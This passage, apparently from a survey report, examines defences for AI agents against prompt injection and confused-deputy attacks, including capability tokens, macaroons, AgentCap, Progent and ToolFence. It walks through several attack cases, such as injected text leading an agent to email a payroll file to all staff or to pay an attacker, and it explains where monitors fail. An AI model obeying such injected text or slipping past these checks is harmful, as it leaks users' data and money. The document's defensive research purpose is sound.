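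For a confidential project, the host would refuse `write_file` until the developer had removed or wrapped the usage reporting. The analysis doesn't use a language model, so prompt injection can't change its result. Each wrapper applies to a single operation because one server may handle several requests at once, each with its own policy.

The researchers tested a prototype on a real server for programming tools, in three situations. Each had a version that the system should allow and a slightly different one that it should block:

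- An agent saves an API key in the project folder and adds instructions to a settings file in the user's home folder. In the harmful version, the model guesses the wrong folder for the key.
- A developer works on open-source and confidential code with the same server. In the harmful version, the server secretly reports usage.
- An agent copies a configuration file into a project and later publishes the project on GitHub. In the harmful version, the file contains a secret key.

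They recorded sessions with two small Claude models and replayed them under four kinds of protection:

| Protection | Intended versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around the whole server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis with wrapped effects | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The fixed sandbox blocked the legitimate change to the settings file because its rules banned such changes in general. Code analysis alone also blocked it, because it could not determine where the tool would write. In the GitHub case, the full system could either cut off the network or hide the configuration file and still let the rest of the project reach GitHub.

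The designers tested the method on six cases they chose, which shows that it can work but not how often it would fail in ordinary use. Replaying recorded sessions makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show whether an agent can finish its task after a refusal. The paper gives no figures for speed. The prototype handles only tools written in Rust, a language whose strict rules make code easier to analyse. Many tools are written in Python or JavaScript, where the researchers expect the analysis to reject more legitimate calls. Developers also have to edit their tools, although a host that refuses unwrapped tools would give them a reason to.

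The larger omission is that the experiment did not test how to get the right policy. An "oracle" supplied it for every request, including the knowledge that a particular file held a secret, so the results concern only enforcement. Adam and colleagues suggest that people or a language model could write the policies, but leave the accuracy of those policies to other work.

Adam and colleagues designed the system to protect against negligent or confused developers, not malicious ones like postmark-mcp's developer. Its network rules distinguish only between domains. An honest email tool sends the message's contents to Postmark's domain, as postmark-mcp did, so the two would probably have had the same synopsis. As a future extension, the researchers propose contracts for web services, which could distinguish reading a social media post from publishing one. A contract for Postmark's service could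 treat each recipient as a separate effect.

### Checking effects afterwards

If a host can't prevent an unwanted effect, it may still be able to detect it, provided the evidence doesn't come from the tool. The reply from `sendEmail` listed one recipient, but Postmark's log would have shown two. Koi and Snyk both advised users to search their email logs for the thief's domain. A program could look up each message in the log and compare its recipients with those in the agent's call, which would have caught postmark-mcp after the first stolen email.

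Testing can also reveal such effects before real data is at stake. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) describes a test environment that runs MCP servers in a container and records the requests they send to outside services. If somebody had run version 1.0.16 in such an environment and compared the recorded requests with the calls, they would have found the extra address. But a malicious server can behave well at first. Bühler and colleagues' list of attacks includes a weather tool that changes its description only after the third call.

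The host can inspect some effects before making them permanent. When a tool in Adam and colleagues' prototype runs a shell command, the command's changes to files go into a temporary layer. The system examines them when the command ends and discards any that break the policy. This works for files because nobody else has seen the changes yet, but an email would already have been sent by the time the system checked.

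### Local tools and remote servers

Most of these controls assume that the tool runs on a machine the host controls. For a local server, the host can choose the version of the code and limit the server's files, settings and connections. It has to do this before the server starts, because the start-up code runs before the agent calls any tool.

The host can pin and check a remote server's definition, but the code runs on the provider's machine, and the provider can replace it at any time without changing the definition. Beyond that check, the host controls only the arguments it sends with each call and any credentials that go with them. In Microsoft's invoice scenario, the bank-checking server was remote, so no sandbox in the finance department could have kept the thirty invoices from the thief once the agent had sent them.

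One advantage of remote servers is that their code can't read the user's SSH key from the disk, so an attacker has to persuade the agent to send it. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* advises companies to run trusted servers locally and untrusted ones remotely, by which it means in containers on infrastructure that the company or its supplier manages. Connecting to a server on an unknown author's own machine protects the user's disk just as well, but it doesn't protect the data in each call.

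Remote attestation could give the host some control back. Special hardware on the server produces a signed statement of which program is running, and the host compares it with the program it has analysed. Adam and colleagues' design needs this for remote tools, because otherwise a provider could submit one program for analysis and run another, but they did not build it. Even with attestation, the host would know what the program does but nothing about the other services it sends data to.

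This last limit also applies to many local tools, because they are mostly a thin layer over someone else's service. The postmark-mcp server ran on the user's machine, where a host could have confined it tightly. But to work, it needed a Postmark access token, which it read from its settings at startup, and that token let it send any message to anyone.

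## Can capability tokens limit what a deceived agent does?

A token that permits only one message to one recipient is a capability. Suppose Postmark had accepted such tokens instead of one token for all email, and the host had sent one with each call to postmark-mcp. Postmark would then have refused any request that also listed the thief's address, even though the server's code was malicious.

### How rights travel with references

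The idea goes back to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn on computers that run several programs at once. Miller and colleagues classify Dennis and Van Horn's design as following the object-capability model, in which a capability is a reference from one running piece of software, or object, to another. An object can send messages only to objects it has references to, and a message can carry further references.

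Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are objects, and Alice has references to the other two. Alice can give Bob access to Carol by sending him her reference to Carol. She needs a reference to Bob to do this, so rights can't spread between objects that have no connection. According to *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an article from the code-security company Semgrep, an object can get a capability only by creating the resource, receiving the capability from another object, or starting with it.

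Alice can also give Bob less access than she has, which is called attenuation. If Carol is a folder, Alice can create an intermediary that passes on only requests to read one subfolder, and give Bob a reference to the intermediary. To be able to revoke Bob's access later, she can add an off switch to the intermediary and keep control of it. Once she uses it, Bob's reference stops working, and so do any copies he has passed on.

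Capabilities would have kept Hardy's compiler from overwriting the billing file. Tymshare's operators would have given the compiler a reference to the statistics file, and each user would have supplied a reference to an output file instead of a name. The compiler would have written statistics through the first reference and debugging output through the second. Users had no reference to the billing file, and typing its name would not have let the compiler write to it, because a name carries no rights. A careless programmer could still have mixed up the two references, but a user could not have caused that mistake by choosing a particular file name.

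### Three objections to capabilities

Miller and colleagues wrote their paper to answer three common objections to capabilities. One is that capabilities are only a different way of storing an access-control list, the list of who may use a file. Permissions can be shown in a table with a row for each program and a column for each file. An access-control list stores a column and a capability system stores a row, so at any moment they can hold the same information.

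Miller and colleagues reply that the two differ in use. With access-control lists, a program names a file and the system looks up the permission separately, which is how the compiler got confused. The lists must also name everything that has access, but programs start and stop too often to be listed individually. In practice the lists name user accounts instead, so every program gets all the rights of the person running it.

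Another objection is that capabilities leak. Boebert gave an example in 1984 in which Bob is allowed to read secret files and Alice is not. Alice has the right to write to a public file, and she stores that right in the file. Bob reads it and can then copy secrets into the file. But this works only if a program can store a capability as ordinary data, and most capability systems keep capabilities separate from data.

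The remaining objection is that nobody can take a capability back, and Alice's intermediary with the off switch answers it.

These last two answers rely on an operating system or programming language that controls every reference. A token sent over a network is just a string that anyone can copy and pass on. Miller and colleagues call this version "capabilities as keys" and accept that both objections apply to it. Most of the tokens that developers propose for agents are keys in this sense, so their designers have to add expiry times, lists of cancelled tokens or checks on who is presenting them.

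### Macaroons: tokens that holders can only narrow

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a token whose holder can add restrictions, called caveats, but can't remove them. Macaroons use HMAC, a keyed hash that takes a secret key and a message and produces a short string. Nobody can produce that string without the key, or work out the key from the string. The string can also serve as the key for the next hash.

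Take the order with $80 left to refund, and suppose that the shop's payment service has a secret key K. A token for one refund takes six steps:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "token 7401")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "operation = refund")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "order = 5512")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "amount <= 80")
s4 = HMAC(s3, "time < 12:00")
s5 = HMAC(s4, "use once: 93c1")
```

The payment service computes s0 and gives it to the host with the label "token 7401". This token has no caveats, so it allows everything. The host can then add the five caveats without contacting the service again. The finished token contains the label, the caveats in plain text and the final string s5, but none of the earlier strings.

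When the token arrives with a request, the payment service starts from K and repeats the calculation with the caveats in the token. If the result matches s5, nobody has altered the caveats. The service then accepts the request only if it satisfies every caveat.

Suppose that an attacker gets hold of the token:

- He changes the limit from $80 to $800. The calculation no longer ends in s5, and he can't produce the string it does end in without s2.
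- He deletes the last caveat. The token would now have to end in s4, which he doesn't have.
- He adds a caveat that says "amount <= 800". He can do this, because he has s5 and can continue the chain from it. But the old caveat still applies, so the limit is still $80.

An honest holder can use the same method to add "amount <= 30" before passing the token to a less trusted agent.

The hash chain can't stop anyone from copying the token. To make the token work only once, the payment service has to record its number, 93c1, in the same indivisible step as the payment, and refuse that number from then on. Every copy contains the number, including copies with extra caveats, so all the copies together allow only one refund. The service still has to check the order's current balance.

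### Requiring approval from someone else

A caveat can also require proof from another service, such as proof from the shop's approval service that a manager has approved the refund. The host creates a new key and puts two encrypted copies of it in the caveat. The approval service can decrypt one copy, along with the condition that a manager has agreed, and the payment service can decrypt the other. Once the manager agrees, the approval service uses the key to make a second macaroon. The payment service pays the refund only if it receives both macaroons.

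The agent can ask for this approval but can't forge it, whatever text the model has read. The second macaroon can expire within seconds. The sender also ties it to the original token, so a dishonest service that receives it can't use it elsewhere.

### Practical limits of macaroons

Only a service that knows K can check a macaroon of this kind, and anyone who knows K can also make new ones. Biscuit, a newer format that *Vouchsafe* (2026) describes, uses public-key signatures instead, so other parties can check its tokens too. Such signatures are slower, but the difference is negligible next to the time a language model takes to answer. On Birgisson and colleagues' server, an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds and an RSA signature took 458. In a talk, Madden (2024) gave a more practical reason to hesitate about macaroons, which is that they have no official standard and few people like their most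 common software library.

Caveats also restrict only what their author thought of. Birgisson and colleagues give the example of a storage service that allows only reading and later adds a delete operation. Its old tokens may have no caveat about operations, because reading was the only one, so they would now allow deletion. The service has to refuse the new operation to old tokens by default. Tymshare made a similar mistake when it gave an existing compiler a new licence.

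### What capabilities provably can't prevent

Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) tested the claims for capabilities mathematically in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They defined a small programming language in which code runs with different levels of authority, and gave it two sets of rules. Under access control, a program may hold a reference to any location, and the system checks its rights when it writes there. Under capabilities, a program can't obtain a reference to a location it has no right to write to. They proved that the two are not equivalent, because access control allows everything that capabilities allow, as well as some programs that capabilities block.

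They also gave what they believe is the first formal definition of freedom from confused-deputy attacks. Let r be a location that the attacker wants to change, and let H<sub>c</sub>(r) be its final value when the attacker runs code c. The system is safe if, for every such r and c, at least one of these is true:

- H<sub>c</sub>(r) = H<sub>c′</sub>(r) for any other code c′, so the attacker has no influence on the result.
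- The attacker could have put the value H<sub>c</sub>(r) in r with his own rights, so he didn't need a deputy.

By this definition, capabilities stop one of the four kinds of attack in the paper:

| What the attacker does | Example | Do capabilities stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses where the deputy writes | The compiler and the billing file | Yes |
| Chooses the value that the deputy writes | A web server passes a malicious command to a database | No |
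| Sets a condition that the deputy acts on | The deputy writes 41 or 42, depending on a setting that the attacker controls | No |
| Supplies a value for a location that the deputy looks up | The deputy's memory already contains a reference to the protected location | No |

Rajani and colleagues proved that capabilities stop every attack if neither the deputy's code nor the initial memory contains a reference to anything the attacker wants to change. They acknowledge that this condition makes the language useless for almost all practical purposes. For example, a payment agent that met it could not make payments.

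Their alternative is to track provenance by labelling each value with the least trusted source that influenced it. The system then refuses to write a value with a low label to a protected location. Tracking only copied values stops every attack in the table except the one that sets a condition. Full tracking also covers influence on the program's decisions, and they proved that it stops all confused-deputy attacks in their language. But it also blocks some harmless programs, including one that the attacker has no part in. The designer also has to mark code as an exception where outside influence is legitimate, such as when a customer's program affects the size of the compiler's bill.

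The capabilities in this proof let their holder write any value to a location. The refund token is stricter because it also limits the value. An attacker who deceives the agent can still choose whether to make the refund and how much of the $80 to pay, but nothing else.

### Should the model or the host hold the token?

A token in the model's context is text, so an attacker can try to get the agent to copy it into an email or a search query. It may also end up in chat logs. The danger depends on what the token allows. Someone who found the refund token could make only one refund on order 5512 before noon, and the money would go to the customer, but someone who found the Postmark token could send email as the company until someone cancelled it.

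The host can avoid the leak by keeping the token and adding it to a call after the model proposes the call. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) proposes a secure module, possibly with its own hardware, that holds every private key and returns only signed or encrypted results. No key enters a model's context, so the model can't reveal one.

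But a host that automatically adds whichever token fits would recreate ambient authority. To avoid this, the host could show the model a label for each token, such as `refund-1`, and require it to choose one. An attacker who got the agent to email him the label could not use it. Unix treats open files similarly, in that a program refers to each one by a small number that means nothing outside that program. Miller and colleagues consider these numbers nearly equivalent to object capabilities.

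Another defence is to tie the token to its holder. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, built a broker, a program that issues tokens and checks every tool call. The broker accepts a token only from the agent it was issued to. It accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. But a stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim agent's identity, so this defence is only as strong as the system that identifies agents.

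All these measures protect the token from theft, but an attacker who can persuade the agent to use the token for him doesn't need to steal it.

### When the agent picks the wrong capability

Suppose a user asks an agent to email the payroll file to the accountant and the holiday rota to all staff. The host gives the agent one capability to email the accountant and another to email the staff list. A line hidden in the rota claims that staff need the payroll file too. The agent then uses the staff-list capability to send the payroll file along with the rota, which reveals everyone's salary to all staff.

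Both capabilities were valid, and the user had asked for both emails. The compiler's programmer decided once which output went to which file, but a language model decides again each time, based on input that may include the attacker's text.

Narrower capabilities would help prevent the leak. If one covered only "send the payroll file to the accountant" and the other only "send the rota to all staff", neither would let the agent send the payroll file to all staff. The host would also have to fix the text of the messages, or the agent could paste the salaries into the email to staff. The host would then have specified both emails completely, leaving the model very little to do. This is reasonable for a payment but impossible for a task whose steps depend on what the agent finds along the way.

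### AgentCap: tokens combined with provenance

In *AgentCap*, Suresh and Gao (2026) designed a system that issues a signed token for each tool call. They concluded that narrow tokens are not enough when an attacker can change the arguments of a legitimate call, so they added simple provenance tracking.

In their banking example, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds and works once. Before issuing it, a policy engine outside the model checks several things, including whether the agent has permission to read the balance and whether the stated purpose is on an approved list. The model supplies the purpose, so a deceived model can supply an approved one. The check on the recipient is harder to evade because the recipient must appear in the user's request or another source trusted under the policy. The engine rejects a recipient that appears only in, for example, a stranger's message.

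The researchers tested AgentCap on InjecAgent and on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 949 attacks on agents that handle banking, travel, Slack messages and office work:

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | Attack success with AgentCap | Fall in utility when not under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
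| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 5.9 points |

These improvements are large, and the drawbacks are moderate. The attacks that still worked on GPT-4o fell into three groups. Some aimed only to make the agent say something, which a check on tool calls can't stop. Some changed an argument that the policy didn't protect. The rest arrived through a field that the policy should have marked as untrusted but didn't.

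The results probably overstate somewhat how well AgentCap works. The researchers wrote the policies after reading the benchmarks' descriptions of the users' tasks, which a company can't do for requests nobody has made yet. They ran each test once. They also used the same attacks as on the unprotected agent, so none was designed to get around AgentCap.

The benchmark results also don't show how much of the protection comes from the tokens. In a smaller scenario, a version that limited only the lifetime and number of calls let eight calls through before its budget ran out, while the full system blocked all three malicious calls. The provenance check and the other policy rules therefore probably provide much of the protection. When the policy engine issues a token each time the model proposes an acceptable call, the token is in effect a signed record of the monitor's approval. The signature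 is most useful when a different program has to check that approval later.

Like Rajani and colleagues' tracking of copied values, AgentCap's provenance check can catch a recipient that came from an attacker, but it can't detect an attacker's influence on whether the agent acts at all. In the payroll example, the user had named both files and both recipients, so the check would pass.

AgentCap also gives each agent a trust score, which falls with every refused call. An attacker who can't steal from an agent could therefore still disrupt it by triggering refusals. An agent starts at 0.8, the minimum score for sending money in the sample policy, and one refusal cuts the score to 0.56. At the default recovery rate, the agent would then need 79 normal outcomes before it could get another payment token.

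### OAuth scopes and resource indicators

MCP uses OAuth for authorisation. An OAuth token carries scopes, which are named permissions such as "read files" or "make refunds". Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends that servers tell the host which scopes a request needs, so that the host doesn't ask for more than necessary. The server checks the scopes itself, so nothing a deceived model writes can override them.

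Scopes are usually broad, however. A refund scope would typically cover every order, and a shop could hardly define a new scope for each one. An agent's scopes can also accumulate. According to Descope, which sells login software, if a call needs a scope that the current token lacks, the host requests a new token with the old scopes and the new one. Attenuation, by contrast, removes rights at each step.

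A resource indicator limits where a token works. When the host requests a token, it names the server it wants to use, and Model Context Protocol (2026) requires servers to check that a token is meant for them. A malicious weather server that receives the user's token therefore can't use it at the payment server. But the indicator doesn't limit what the agent does at the server the token is meant for.

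Developers can combine OAuth and macaroons. Birgisson and colleagues suggest building OAuth tokens as macaroons, and Madden shows how a scope, an intended server or an expiry time can become a caveat. The refund token could start as an ordinary OAuth token for the payment service, with the order and amount added as further caveats if the service supported them.

### When is an MCP handle a capability?

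Until July 2026, an MCP server could keep a shopping basket for each session, a continuing connection with a host. Session length varied between hosts, and some opened a new session for every tool call, which lost the basket. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) proposed removing sessions, and the current version of the protocol does so. A server now creates a basket on request and returns a handle such as `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model includes in later calls as an ordinary argument.

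If the server has user accounts and checks them on every call, the handle is only a name. If the server has no accounts, the handle is a capability, because the server can check only whether the caller knows it, and anyone who does can use the basket. Alexander recommends giving such a handle a limited lifetime and at least 128 random bits, which makes guessing it impractical.

This second kind of handle has to pass through the model's context, and Alexander expects such handles to leak into chat logs and the prompts of other agents. A leak is acceptable if the handle gives access to a basket of shoes, but not if it gives access to a bank account.

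Checking the user's account stops other people from using a stolen handle, but it doesn't stop the agent from using the wrong one. If a user has a personal basket and an office basket, injected text can lead the agent to use one basket's handle in place of the other's, and the server will accept the call because the user owns both. Handles also have no built-in way to pass on a weaker right, such as permission to add items but not to pay.

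### Passing narrower rights to sub-agents

An agent often gives part of its task to a sub-agent. Dantuluri and Sundi found that three popular frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, have no built-in way to narrow the rights it passes along with the work. MCP ties each token to one server but doesn't narrow the token's rights when one agent passes work to another.

At each handover, their broker issues a new token that can only allow less than the old one. In 2,000 simulated handovers, a hijacked sub-agent could take 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when it received the main agent's credentials. The drop is this large because each simulated sub-task needed only one or two actions and the token covered exactly those. The useful finding is that the damage depends on the size of the sub-task rather than the size of the company.

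Dantuluri and Sundi, whose company sells a product based on the same principles, also report that the broker blocks confused-deputy attacks. The broker can do this only when the attacker wants something the token doesn't allow.

A broker has to take part in every handover. *CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) instead uses macaroons, which let an agent add caveats to a token itself. For example, one agent limits a token to the projects database, and the next limits it to reading. Narrowing a token was 30 times faster than exchanging it through a central server, and the system used up to three times less bandwidth. The central server still has to check the token when an agent uses it. The gains in speed and bandwidth matter for a company with very many agents, but both methods can restrict a sub-agent equally tightly.

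Veski and colleagues acknowledge that macaroons can't determine which rights a request needs. A search program therefore compares the user's words with a list of available permissions and puts the closest matches in the first token. For about 90% of test requests, it found every permission needed, so roughly one task in ten would start without a permission it needed.

AgentCap allows less flexible narrowing. If a parent agent's token covers action a and resource r, with a budget of b calls, expiry time e and d further handovers, the sub-agent's token must satisfy

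a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

Under these rules, a parent can give a sub-agent fewer calls or less time, but it can't limit the sub-agent's bank transfers to one supplier. The rules also don't stop a parent with one call left from giving three sub-agents one call each, unless the gateway counts all their calls against the parent's budget. The refund token avoids this problem because all its copies share the same single-use number.

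Semgrep has proposed adding capabilities to A2A, a protocol for communication between agents. An agent summarising a company's first-quarter reports would request permission to read the folder containing them until one o'clock. It could then let a sub-agent read one file until half past twelve. If a report contained an instruction to delete all files, the agent would have no capability to do so, but the text could still make the summary false.

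The deceived agent could also ask the server for permission to delete files. Under the proposal, the server grants only the permissions its policy allows, so the request would fail if the policy ruled out deletion for this task.

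## Who decides what an agent may do in each task?

An agent summarising quarterly reports doesn't need to delete files, but the same agent does when the user asks it to clear out old drafts. A single policy for both tasks would either block the second or be too permissive for the first. Nobody can write a separate policy in advance for every request, so several systems have a language model write one when the request arrives.

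The policy may also need to change partway through a task. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to log in to a website. The site emails a one-time code and displays an instruction to enter it on a confirmation page. To follow that instruction and finish the job, the agent has to open the user's mailbox, which the user never mentioned. An attacker's instruction would reach the agent in the same way.

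### Progent's changing policy

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that updates its policy while the agent works. A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool, usually with conditions on the arguments, for example:

```
allow send_slack_message when { recipient == "alice" }
```

A language model writes the rules, but an ordinary program applies them. The program checks "forbid" rules before "allow" rules and refuses any call that no rule allows.

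The paper's main example involves email and Slack, and has five steps:

1. The model reads the user's request and the list of tools, and writes a first policy, P<sub>1</sub>.
2. As the agent works, the model proposes P<sub>2</sub>, which adds tools that P<sub>1</sub> left out. This is an expansion, so it needs approval.
3. The model proposes P<sub>3</sub>, which allows Slack messages only to Alice. This is a narrowing, so it takes effect automatically.
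4. The agent proposes a `send_email` call that the policy doesn't allow. Progent refuses it and returns an error message that gives the reason and repeats the user's request.
5. The agent goes back to the request and completes it.

The model proposes each policy update in two stages. It first decides whether an update might be needed, based on the request, the tools and the latest call, but not the result of that call. It reads the result and writes a new policy only if it decides that an update might be needed. Text hidden in an irrelevant file therefore usually doesn't reach the stage that writes the policy.

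### How Progent compares two policies

Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and an expansion in every other case. Progent makes the comparison with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can make a logical formula true. For each tool, let Φ<sub>P</sub>(v) mean that P allows a call with arguments v, which requires that no "forbid" rule matches v and at least one "allow" rule does. The solver then tests whether

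∀v: Φ<sub>P′</sub>(v) ⇒ Φ<sub>P</sub>(v)

In effect, it searches for a call that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't. If it finds one, the update needs approval.

An update also counts as an expansion when the old and new policies overlap but neither contains the other. Suppose the old policy allows Slack messages to Alice or Bob, and the new one allows them to Alice or Carol. The new policy drops Bob, but it is an expansion because it allows messages to Carol. The same is true of an update that removes fifty colleagues and adds one stranger. Counting permitted calls would wrongly classify that update as a restriction, even though the stranger might be the attacker.

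The drawback is that the approver has to accept or reject the whole update. If he rejects it because of Carol, the agent can still write to Bob. A better version might drop Bob automatically and ask only about Carol, but the published algorithm doesn't split updates this way.

Between approvals, then, the set of permitted calls can only shrink, whatever text the model has read. But the solver compares the new policy with the old one, not with what the user wanted. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a supplier whose account number it still has to look up. The first policy may have to allow a payment to any account. Injected text could then get the model to restrict payments to the attacker's account, which would block payment to the supplier. The solver would accept this change because the old policy already allowed payment to the attacker's account.

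In a similar banking example, Shi and colleagues avoid this by taking the account number only from a lookup tool that returns trusted recipients, though the developer has to know which tool to trust. Developers and companies can also write fixed rules for all tasks, such as a ban on deleting databases. Progent applies these rules first, and no policy written by the model can override a ban.

### A criticism of Progent's updates

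In March 2026, Villa, Kohno and colleagues criticised an earlier version of Progent in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*. That version had tools for finding mistakes in policies, including rules with overlapping conditions, but they were concerned that its policy updates still depended on the model to filter out malicious instructions in a tool's output. If the model failed, an update might "inadvertently relax security constraints". They recommended that a separate model, isolated from the agent, evaluate each update.

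The solver in the later version is a better remedy for part of this problem because its answer doesn't depend on how persuasive the injected text is, whereas a second model could be fooled too. If an update allows even one new call, Progent will detect it.

Detecting an expansion of the policy only helps if someone then refuses it. An operator can set Progent to approve all expansions, which lets a deceived model relax the policy, as Villa and colleagues feared. Most published tests of Progent used this setting.

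### Progent's results

AgentDojo, which Suresh and Gao also used to test AgentCap, pairs a user task with an attacker's task hidden in the data the agent reads, then checks which of the two the agent carried out. The original version has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker's tasks, which make 629 pairs. Agent Security Bench (ASB) covers ten other scenarios and includes attacks through tool results and the agent's memory.

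Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o as the agent and to write the policies. Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, while utility stayed about the same. The researchers approved every expansion to simulate a careless user, so these are good results for an unfavourable setting.

Most of the ASB attacks that still worked used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. The model that writes the policy and the agent both pick tools by reading their definitions, so a misleading description can fool both. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could tell such tools apart without knowing which ones to trust.

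They also used AgentDojo to compare four ways of handling policy updates. The attack success rate was 2.5% with the first policy and no updates, so most of the protection came from rules the model wrote before the agent had read anything an attacker could have planted. Approving all updates reduced the rate to 1.0%, and refusing all expansions reduced it slightly further. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the rate was zero.

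That zero depends on the researchers' assumption that the user has strong security awareness, would never allow payments to unspecified recipients, and would reject any update that added a malicious address. The result shows that the requests contained enough information for such a user to stop the attacks, but not that ordinary users would.

Only 6% of updates were expansions. This is encouraging, but it is a share of updates, not tasks, so it doesn't measure how often a user would be interrupted. Many AgentDojo requests state a clear goal, and a vaguer request, such as "sort out my trip", would probably lead to more expansions.

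Progent also reduced attack success to around 1% in tests with real agent software, including LangChain, OpenAI's Agents SDK and the coding agent OpenHands. It can run as a proxy between an existing agent and its tools without changing the agent's code, but in that setup it misses calls to tools built into the host.

### The right tool and the wrong recipient

ToolFence concentrates on attacks in which the agent uses the tool the user wanted, but with the attacker's argument. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the company named in a particular bill, and the bill names BillPay. A message from somewhere else contains an instruction to pay Mallory, the attacker. The agent might propose either of these calls:

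```
send_money(BillPay, 100)
send_money(Mallory, 100)
```

A list of permitted tools would allow both, and so would a $100 limit. Invariant's attack on Cursor worked the same way, with an email address in place of a payee.

ToolFence separates the two calls by specifying where each argument must come from. Before the agent starts, a model reads the request and a list of tools that the host controls. It doesn't see the descriptions that outside servers supply, so a poisoned description can't influence the permissions it writes. This protection does require somebody to review each tool and add it to the host's list. The model then gives each argument one of three labels:

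- An attested argument must have an exact value from the user's request or from a trusted record that the host fixed in advance. Here, the amount must be $100.
- A derived argument must appear in the output of a particular tool during the current session. Here, the recipient must come from the tool that read the bill.
- A free argument can have any value the agent chooses. This might suit a payment's reference text.

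If the user had named BillPay in the request, the recipient would be attested too, as it is in the paper's formal version of the example. In both versions, BillPay passes and Mallory doesn't. But the labels have to be right, because an attacker could fill in any recipient that the model marked as free.

The program that checks each call doesn't use a language model. For a call c, a permission γ and the current state μ, it requires

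StageOK(μ, γ) ∧ ToolEffectOK(c, γ) ∧ BindOK(c, γ, μ) ∧ uses left(γ) > 0

In other words, the task must have reached the right stage, the tool and its type of effect must match the permission, every argument must satisfy its label, and the permission must have a use left. The permission for the payment has one use. ToolFence reserves that use before sending the money and keeps it reserved if the outcome is unclear. This would prevent the double refund that could result when ToolGate discards a bad receipt and tries another tool.

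Li and colleagues represent all this as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places as a process advances. A tool's output goes into a place for evidence, but only the user's request or an approved exception can add a token to the place for permissions. Mallory's name can therefore appear in the evidence without giving the agent permission to pay him.

If the agent needs a step that the first plan omitted, such as opening the mailbox for a login code, a separate model decides whether to allow it. This model is instructed to refuse if it is unsure or if the agent has made up a sensitive value, such as a recipient. After an approval, the agent has to propose the call again, and the monitor checks the exact arguments.

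None of this would stop a forged bill. If the attacker can edit the file the user named, Mallory's account passes because it comes from the approved source. The researchers found a similar problem in a test where five of 285 unauthorised calls got through. All five were in one banking task, where the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's, so ToolFence was correctly enforcing what the user had asked for.

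### What ToolFence gains and costs

Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on four benchmarks. The attacks in AgentDojo and ASB hide instructions in content the agent reads, and those in MCPTox hide them in tool descriptions. AgentLAB's attacks are longer and spread a false story across search results, emails, calendar entries and files, so the harmful action looks like a natural next step after several legitimate ones.

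These are the results for the model Qwen3-max, first without ToolFence and then with it:

| Benchmark | Attack success | Utility with no attack | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% | 55.2% → 62.1% |
| ASB | 40.2% → 4.2% | 71.5% → 67.2% | 46.3% → 48.4% |
| MCPTox | 38.1% → 6.1% | 67.2% → 65.4% | 43.4% → 56.2% |
| AgentLAB | 76.3% → 29.4% | 62.4% → 61.1% | 35.1% → 50.3% |

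ToolFence reduced utility by 1.3 to 4.3 percentage points when there was no attack. Under attack, agents completed more of their users' tasks with it than without it, probably because a refusal led them to return to the original request.

The long attacks still worked almost three times in ten. Some presented a fake option, such as an extra search result, that the agent's existing permission allowed. Others made a harmful action look necessary for the task, so the judge granted a permission that was too broad. Checking every call against the rule didn't stop these attacks, because the attacker had got the rule itself changed.

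On ASB, with Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the full ToolFence system had an attack success rate of 5.1%. Removing the checks on arguments raised the rate to 24.0%. Removing the judge hardly affected security, but it reduced utility under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, which was lower than with no defence. A plan made at the start was therefore safe but too rigid, and most of ToolFence's usefulness depended on a model making exceptions to it.

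On 200 AgentDojo tasks with Qwen3-max, ToolFence raised the average running time from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds, or 1.63 times the original. CaMeL, an earlier system that also stopped every AgentDojo attack, took 12.95 times as long and completed only 43.1% of ordinary tasks. ToolFence is faster because most calls fit an existing permission and need no further review by a model. On ASB, having a model judge every call took 3.6 times as long as using no defence, while ToolFence took 1.8 times as long and let slightly fewer attacks through.

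ToolFence's tests don't include Progent, and the two papers' ASB figures can't be compared directly. With no defense, attacks succeeded 70.3% of the time in one paper and 40.2% in the other, because the researchers used different agents and selections of attacks.

### Who should approve an exception?

Progent lets the operator refuse all expansions of an agent's permissions, approve them all, approve them for certain tools, or send them to a person. ToolFence sends them to a model. The best evidence on how well people review such expansions comes from coding agents, whose users often have to approve commands.

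People who see too many permission requests stop reading them, a problem called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these prompts were probably for safe commands, so the high rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

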